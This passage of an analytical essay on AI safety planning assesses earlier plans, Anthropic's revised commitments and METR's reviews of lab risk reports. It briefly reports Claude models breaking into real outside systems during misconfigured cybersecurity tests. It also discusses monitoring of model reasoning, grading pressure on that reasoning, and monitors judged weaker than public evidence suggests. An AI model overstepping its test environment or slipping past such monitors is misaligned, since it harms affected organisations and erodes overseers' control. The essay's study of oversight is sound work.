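In both plans, the most common failure was that people didn't carry out a sound measure or carried out only part of it. The labs didn't make the firm promises to stop that the 2024 plan relied on, and hardly anyone prepared to turn AI labour into solutions. Labs haven't reached the security that Hobbhahn asked for. Monitoring and evaluations are widespread but incomplete. Readable reasoning is the only measure that has lost much of its value, and Hobbhahn's plan included a fallback for that.

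Wrong forecasts come somewhere in between. Hobbhahn's dates were good, while the 2024 plan was too hopeful about politics and the more ambitious research. Whether a failure counts as a wrong forecast or an unexecuted measure also depends on whose plan it was. If the 2024 plan belonged to the labs, they failed to carry it out, but if it belonged to researchers who hoped to persuade the labs, the researchers did their part and were wrong about how the labs would respond. Hobbhahn assumed that governments would do little and that nobody would stop racing, and so far his gloomier assumptions have been more accurate.

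Two plans are a small sample, and both were chosen with hindsight. *Have we already lost?* returned to the 2024 plan because it had gone badly, and few people would ask how the measures in Hobbhahn's post had fared if AI progress had stalled in 2025. Nobody knows, either, how the field would have done without these plans. The labs might have built the same monitors anyway, and the time spent on evaluations might have produced something better.

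Given those limits, the evidence supports Hobbhahn's sort of plan fairly well, but gives less support to the idea that planning is enough. Over these two years, one important measure out of several became obsolete. If most had, Vaintrob would have been right that researchers should learn more before committing themselves, and the hours spent on technical detail would have been largely wasted. A longer and more detailed plan might have done worse, since it would have had more in it that could go out of date.

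Wrong forecasts do the most damage to plans that tie their steps to dates, which Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap doesn't do. The roadmap's first threshold is a tripling of the speed of research labour. METR's estimate suggests that this could come early, although the estimate is of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which isn't quite the same thing. A lab following the roadmap would need to measure the speed of its research labour now, but wouldn't need to rewrite the plan.

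A better forecast or a newer plan won't help much if people don't carry out sound measures. Hobbhahn imagined a lab that had promised to carry out the plan, but no real lab had made that promise. The old plan keeps some value as a list of unfinished work, though it can lose that value because some security measures take years to develop. Hobbhahn's date for AI that can replace a top researcher is the start of 2027. A lab that began work in January 2025 had about two years before then, while one that begins in December 2026 has a few weeks, or a year if the AI arrives at the end of 2027.

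## Whether labs or independent researchers should write the plans

In the 2024 plan and in Hobbhahn's, the most common failure was that people didn't carry out sound measures. That is a reason for labs to write the plans, since a company is more likely to act on measures and dates it chose than on ones strangers posted online. MIRI addressed its 2022 challenge to labs, and Hobbhahn appealed to them too. But a lab has more to gain than anyone else from a plan that lets it keep going. Labs and independent researchers differ in what they know, what they can carry out, what biases them and who can check their work, and neither is better on all four.

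### What a lab knows and controls

A lab's staff can see things that outsiders learn about late or never. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives two examples from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats. If an outsider wrote a plan in late 2025 that relied on those filters, it relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

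Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions from the same document, including that Anthropic had exposed its models' visible reasoning to grading pressure quite a lot. Grading pressure means that training rewards or penalises what a model writes while it reasons, which can teach the model to write whatever scores well. Hobbhahn's first line of defence was to monitor that reasoning, so anyone following his plan needs to know how often it has been exposed to grading pressure, and only the lab can find that out.

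Even so, a lab may have information that nobody there has looked at. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, a request from METR led staff to collect transcripts to share, and they noticed that the search had missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and found nothing else as serious.

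Labs are better placed to carry out a plan. An independent researcher can recommend that a fifth of a lab's chips go to safety research, but only the lab can reallocate them. The lab also decides when to release a model and can assign a person to each task. Nearly all the plans from 2025 lack such assignments, mostly because their writers had nobody to assign.

There is also a moral argument that the labs should write the plans, because they are creating the danger and so owe other people an account of how they mean to deal with it. A lab can also dismiss somebody else's plan as one more opinion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that the company should be publicly accountable for its decisions, but says it can't share everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

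In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn gave a partial answer to this by asking labs to publish detailed plans without the secret parts, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. A lab would disclose its plan to its own staff first, then to outside experts and finally to the public. This order is sensible because staff already know most of the secrets and can tell whether the plan describes the company accurately. Outside experts can question beliefs that everyone inside shares. Members of the public have the least technical knowledge, but they bear much of the risk and don't depend on the lab for their jobs. A lab could easily stop after the experts, though, so committing to a date for each step at the start would help.

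### Promises that Anthropic changed

The case for having labs write the plans assumes that the labs will carry them out. Anthropic is a fair test of this assumption because the 2024 plan relied heavily on the company.

In May 2025 Greenblatt reported that Anthropic had loosened a security requirement days before it was due to take effect, narrowing the range of employees whom the company had to be able to stop from stealing model weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. It may have been, and employees who need access to the weights for their jobs are among the hardest thieves to stop. But a company that decides a requirement is unrealistic a week before the deadline looks as though it is adjusting the requirement to fit what it has managed to do.

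In February 2026 Anthropic made a bigger change, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and gave a fuller reason. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The world could then, on this argument, be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

That argument is respectable, and Clymer faced a version of it when he considered whether his imaginary lab should let its rivals overtake it. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitments, so it could have considered the argument then. Perhaps the company hoped that rivals or governments would make similar commitments, and gave up when they didn't. In that case it left out an important condition, which people who relied on the promise would have been better off knowing.

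Both changes suggest that labs' plans are weak because the labs carrying them out can also rewrite them. If a lab is about to miss a requirement, it can lower the requirement and still fully comply. Independent plans avoid this problem but have a worse one, since labs can ignore them from the start.

Anthropic's practice of publishing its policy helps a little, since it let Greenblatt compare the old requirement with the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. These include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold isn't necessarily looser, but anyone who built a plan around the old one has to check. A lab could make this easier by promising, say, 90 days' notice before it loosens anything, which would prevent last-minute changes but still let it change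 its mind.

### What independents are free to recommend

A lab employee can't easily publish a plan under the company's name that ends with the company closing, but independent researchers can, and some have. Barnett and Scher preferred a halt. Greenblatt and Larsen at least considered having the leading lab stop, though they doubted that a chief executive would agree.

Labs can recommend slowing down, and sometimes do it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recalls that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after several incidents of misbehaviour by AI systems, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But labs seem much less willing to plan for a long stop while their rivals continue, which is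 where an outside view is most useful.

A subtler bias comes from who chooses to work at a lab. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches. He thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Most of the people who would write a lab's plan have presumably decided that its approaches can solve the problems, or they would work somewhere else. Even if they are honest, they can leave out of the plan the scenario in which they are wrong.

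Independent researchers can also compare labs. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR got information about internal AI agents from four competing labs in the same month, which the labs would not have given one another. Cotra, who works at METR, says competitors face serious legal and social obstacles to sharing such details privately, and that attempts to arrange it have gone badly. Labs mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which tend to be too vague to copy. A plan that requires every lab to use the same safeguard therefore needs an independent intermediary.

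A small safety team at a lab also has less time to write plans because it has to test models before each release, whereas the AI Futures Project could spend a year on one scenario. But independent researchers who do detailed work inside labs are short of time too. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours for one question at one company.

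Outside researchers have biases too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, apart from free use of its models, but it still depends on the company for access. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected how it worked and some of its judgement calls. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people in a company's finance department would not be allowed to audit that company.

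METR has still published conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, so these ties don't seem to have silenced it. But any independent researcher has to either stay on reasonable terms with a lab to get inside information or plan with less information.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how much that information matters.

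In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do worse, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

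The public version left out some of the examples they had read, and those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could see this conclusion but couldn't check it against those examples. Someone planning around Anthropic's monitors would know to trust them less, but not what the monitors miss or what to use instead.

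The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research depended much more on withheld evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say when a finding rested on something Anthropic had removed. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason for redacting so much was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a decent safety reason, but a company would also want to hide such evidence for commercial reasons, and nobody outside can tell how much each reason counted.

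Brinsa found a small difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nothing in the public version was false, but a planner who had only that version would probably assume a lower number than one who had seen the 1.97 figure.

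Outsiders who looked only at released models could have been even further off. Mowshowitz says they could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The results for internal models rule that out. METR's best guess was that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Suppose a planner estimates that a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace. The table shows when it would arrive at each of these speeds, and whether a 15-month security project would be finished first.

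| Pace compared with the old one | Months until the capability arrives | Is a 15-month project finished in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, as released models might suggest | 24 | Yes, with 9 months to spare |
| 1.3 times | 18 | Yes, just |
| Twice | 12 | No |
| 3 times | 8 | No |

A planner with only public information could have defended the top row and started the project without hurrying, while one with METR's information would know that the project was probably already late. But METR's range still runs from 8 to 18 months, so access corrected the middle of the estimate more than it reduced the uncertainty. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

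Mowshowitz also guessed right, without access. He had already taken the labs' public warnings at face value, so he made only minor changes to his views when the assessment came out, and he was surprised that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration. But he couldn't get the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from public sources, because Anthropic had removed it. A planner needs that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue over the next year.

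So a plan written without inside access to a lab shouldn't depend on a date, on a particular safeguard working as the lab describes it, or on how fast progress will be after the next model. It can still specify what a lab should do when its research speed doubles, who should be told, and what evidence would justify a pause. It can also cover treaties, inspections and laws about as well as a lab's plan could. Jones found those parts missing in January 2025.

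### One plan for everybody

Some people in AI safety want the whole field to share a single plan that someone keeps up to date and everyone can find. They think the good work people are doing may not add up to anything. If a research group finds a reliable way to detect scheming, for example, someone still has to get every developer to use it, including those who would rather not pay for it. The researchers may assume that policy people will handle this, while the policy people are busy with controls on chip exports. A shared plan would list this step and show that nobody was responsible for it.

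Supporters accept that the first version of a plan would be bad. They think a bad plan is still useful if it is public, because people could see its worst flaw and work on that next, and newcomers would have a better guide than the opinions of whoever they met first. Supporters would also like critics to propose a replacement for anything they attack.

The main objection is that if everyone follows one plan, everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose there are five approaches, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being sound. If the whole field picks one, the chance that anyone is working on a sound approach is 30 percent. If the field splits evenly among the five, that chance rises to 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵), but each approach gets only a fifth of the people. Splitting is better if a fifth of the field is enough to finish the job, but a single plan may be better if the job takes nearly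 everyone.

Nobody knows which of these is true, and the answer probably differs between problems. A treaty needs many people to push for the same terms, but interpretability research can go in several directions at once, and a committee's preference for one seems a poor reason to stop most of the others. A shared plan could call for several approaches, but people could then no longer use it to choose between them, which was part of its appeal.

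The objection is stronger if a lab writes the plan. If Anthropic already employs most of the field's talent, as *Have we already lost?* suggested, a shared plan written there would spread the company's mistakes even further. A rival lab would also have little reason to follow it. Independent researchers should therefore write any shared document. A list of unsolved problems and doubtful assumptions would give most of the benefit of a plan without steering everyone toward the same approach.

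### Ways of sharing the work

Labs could write the plans and let outsiders criticise them, as Anthropic and METR have done with risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. METR criticised another report in May 2026, then published an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Such criticism can evidently improve a document.

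A plan would be harder to review than a risk report, which is mainly about models that exist. Reviewers would need to see the lab's internal forecasts, its staffing and how it divides its computing power. They would also need the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion and to say what the lab had withheld. Cotra adds that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because otherwise nobody can tell a tough reviewer from a friendly one. She thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove.

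In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, an arrangement Amodei had compared to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over the company. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Having several makes it more awkward to drop one, but only a law could give an evaluator the standing of a bank supervisor.

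In a second arrangement, outsiders write the plans and labs adopt them. This requires someone at the lab with the authority to adopt them, which Gebauer's contest lacked. It would also help if the lab publicly answered each recommendation and gave a reason for every refusal. Otherwise it will probably adopt the easy ones and say nothing about the rest, much as labs took up monitoring, which they wanted anyway, faster than they took up security. The outsiders would need a few facts from the lab, such as how long it would take to harden its systems and who can halt a training run. A lab could provide those without revealing how it trains its models.

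Labs and outsiders could also write a plan together under confidentiality. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, that they have real expertise and own no shares in the company, would be a reasonable start for choosing co-authors. Co-authors would also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) describes how it does this when it tests an unreleased model. Staff refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows what it is. Only those working on the test can see the model's outputs, and they keep their code in a separate copy that colleagues can't open.

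These precautions limit how many people can read a draft and notice what is wrong with it. That matters because readers' comments were among the most useful things about Hobbhahn's post. Outsiders who helped two labs would have to keep each lab's secrets from the other, so they couldn't openly point out that the two plans conflict. They also couldn't independently review a plan they had helped write, so a lab that wrote its plan with METR would need a different reviewer with the same access.

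For now, each lab should probably write down what it will do, who will do it, and by when, while independent researchers write the parts that a lab has reason to avoid. These include when the lab should stop, what governments should do if it doesn't, and what happens when two labs' plans can't both work. Independent researchers can start on these without waiting for a lab to give them access, and revise them as more evidence comes out.
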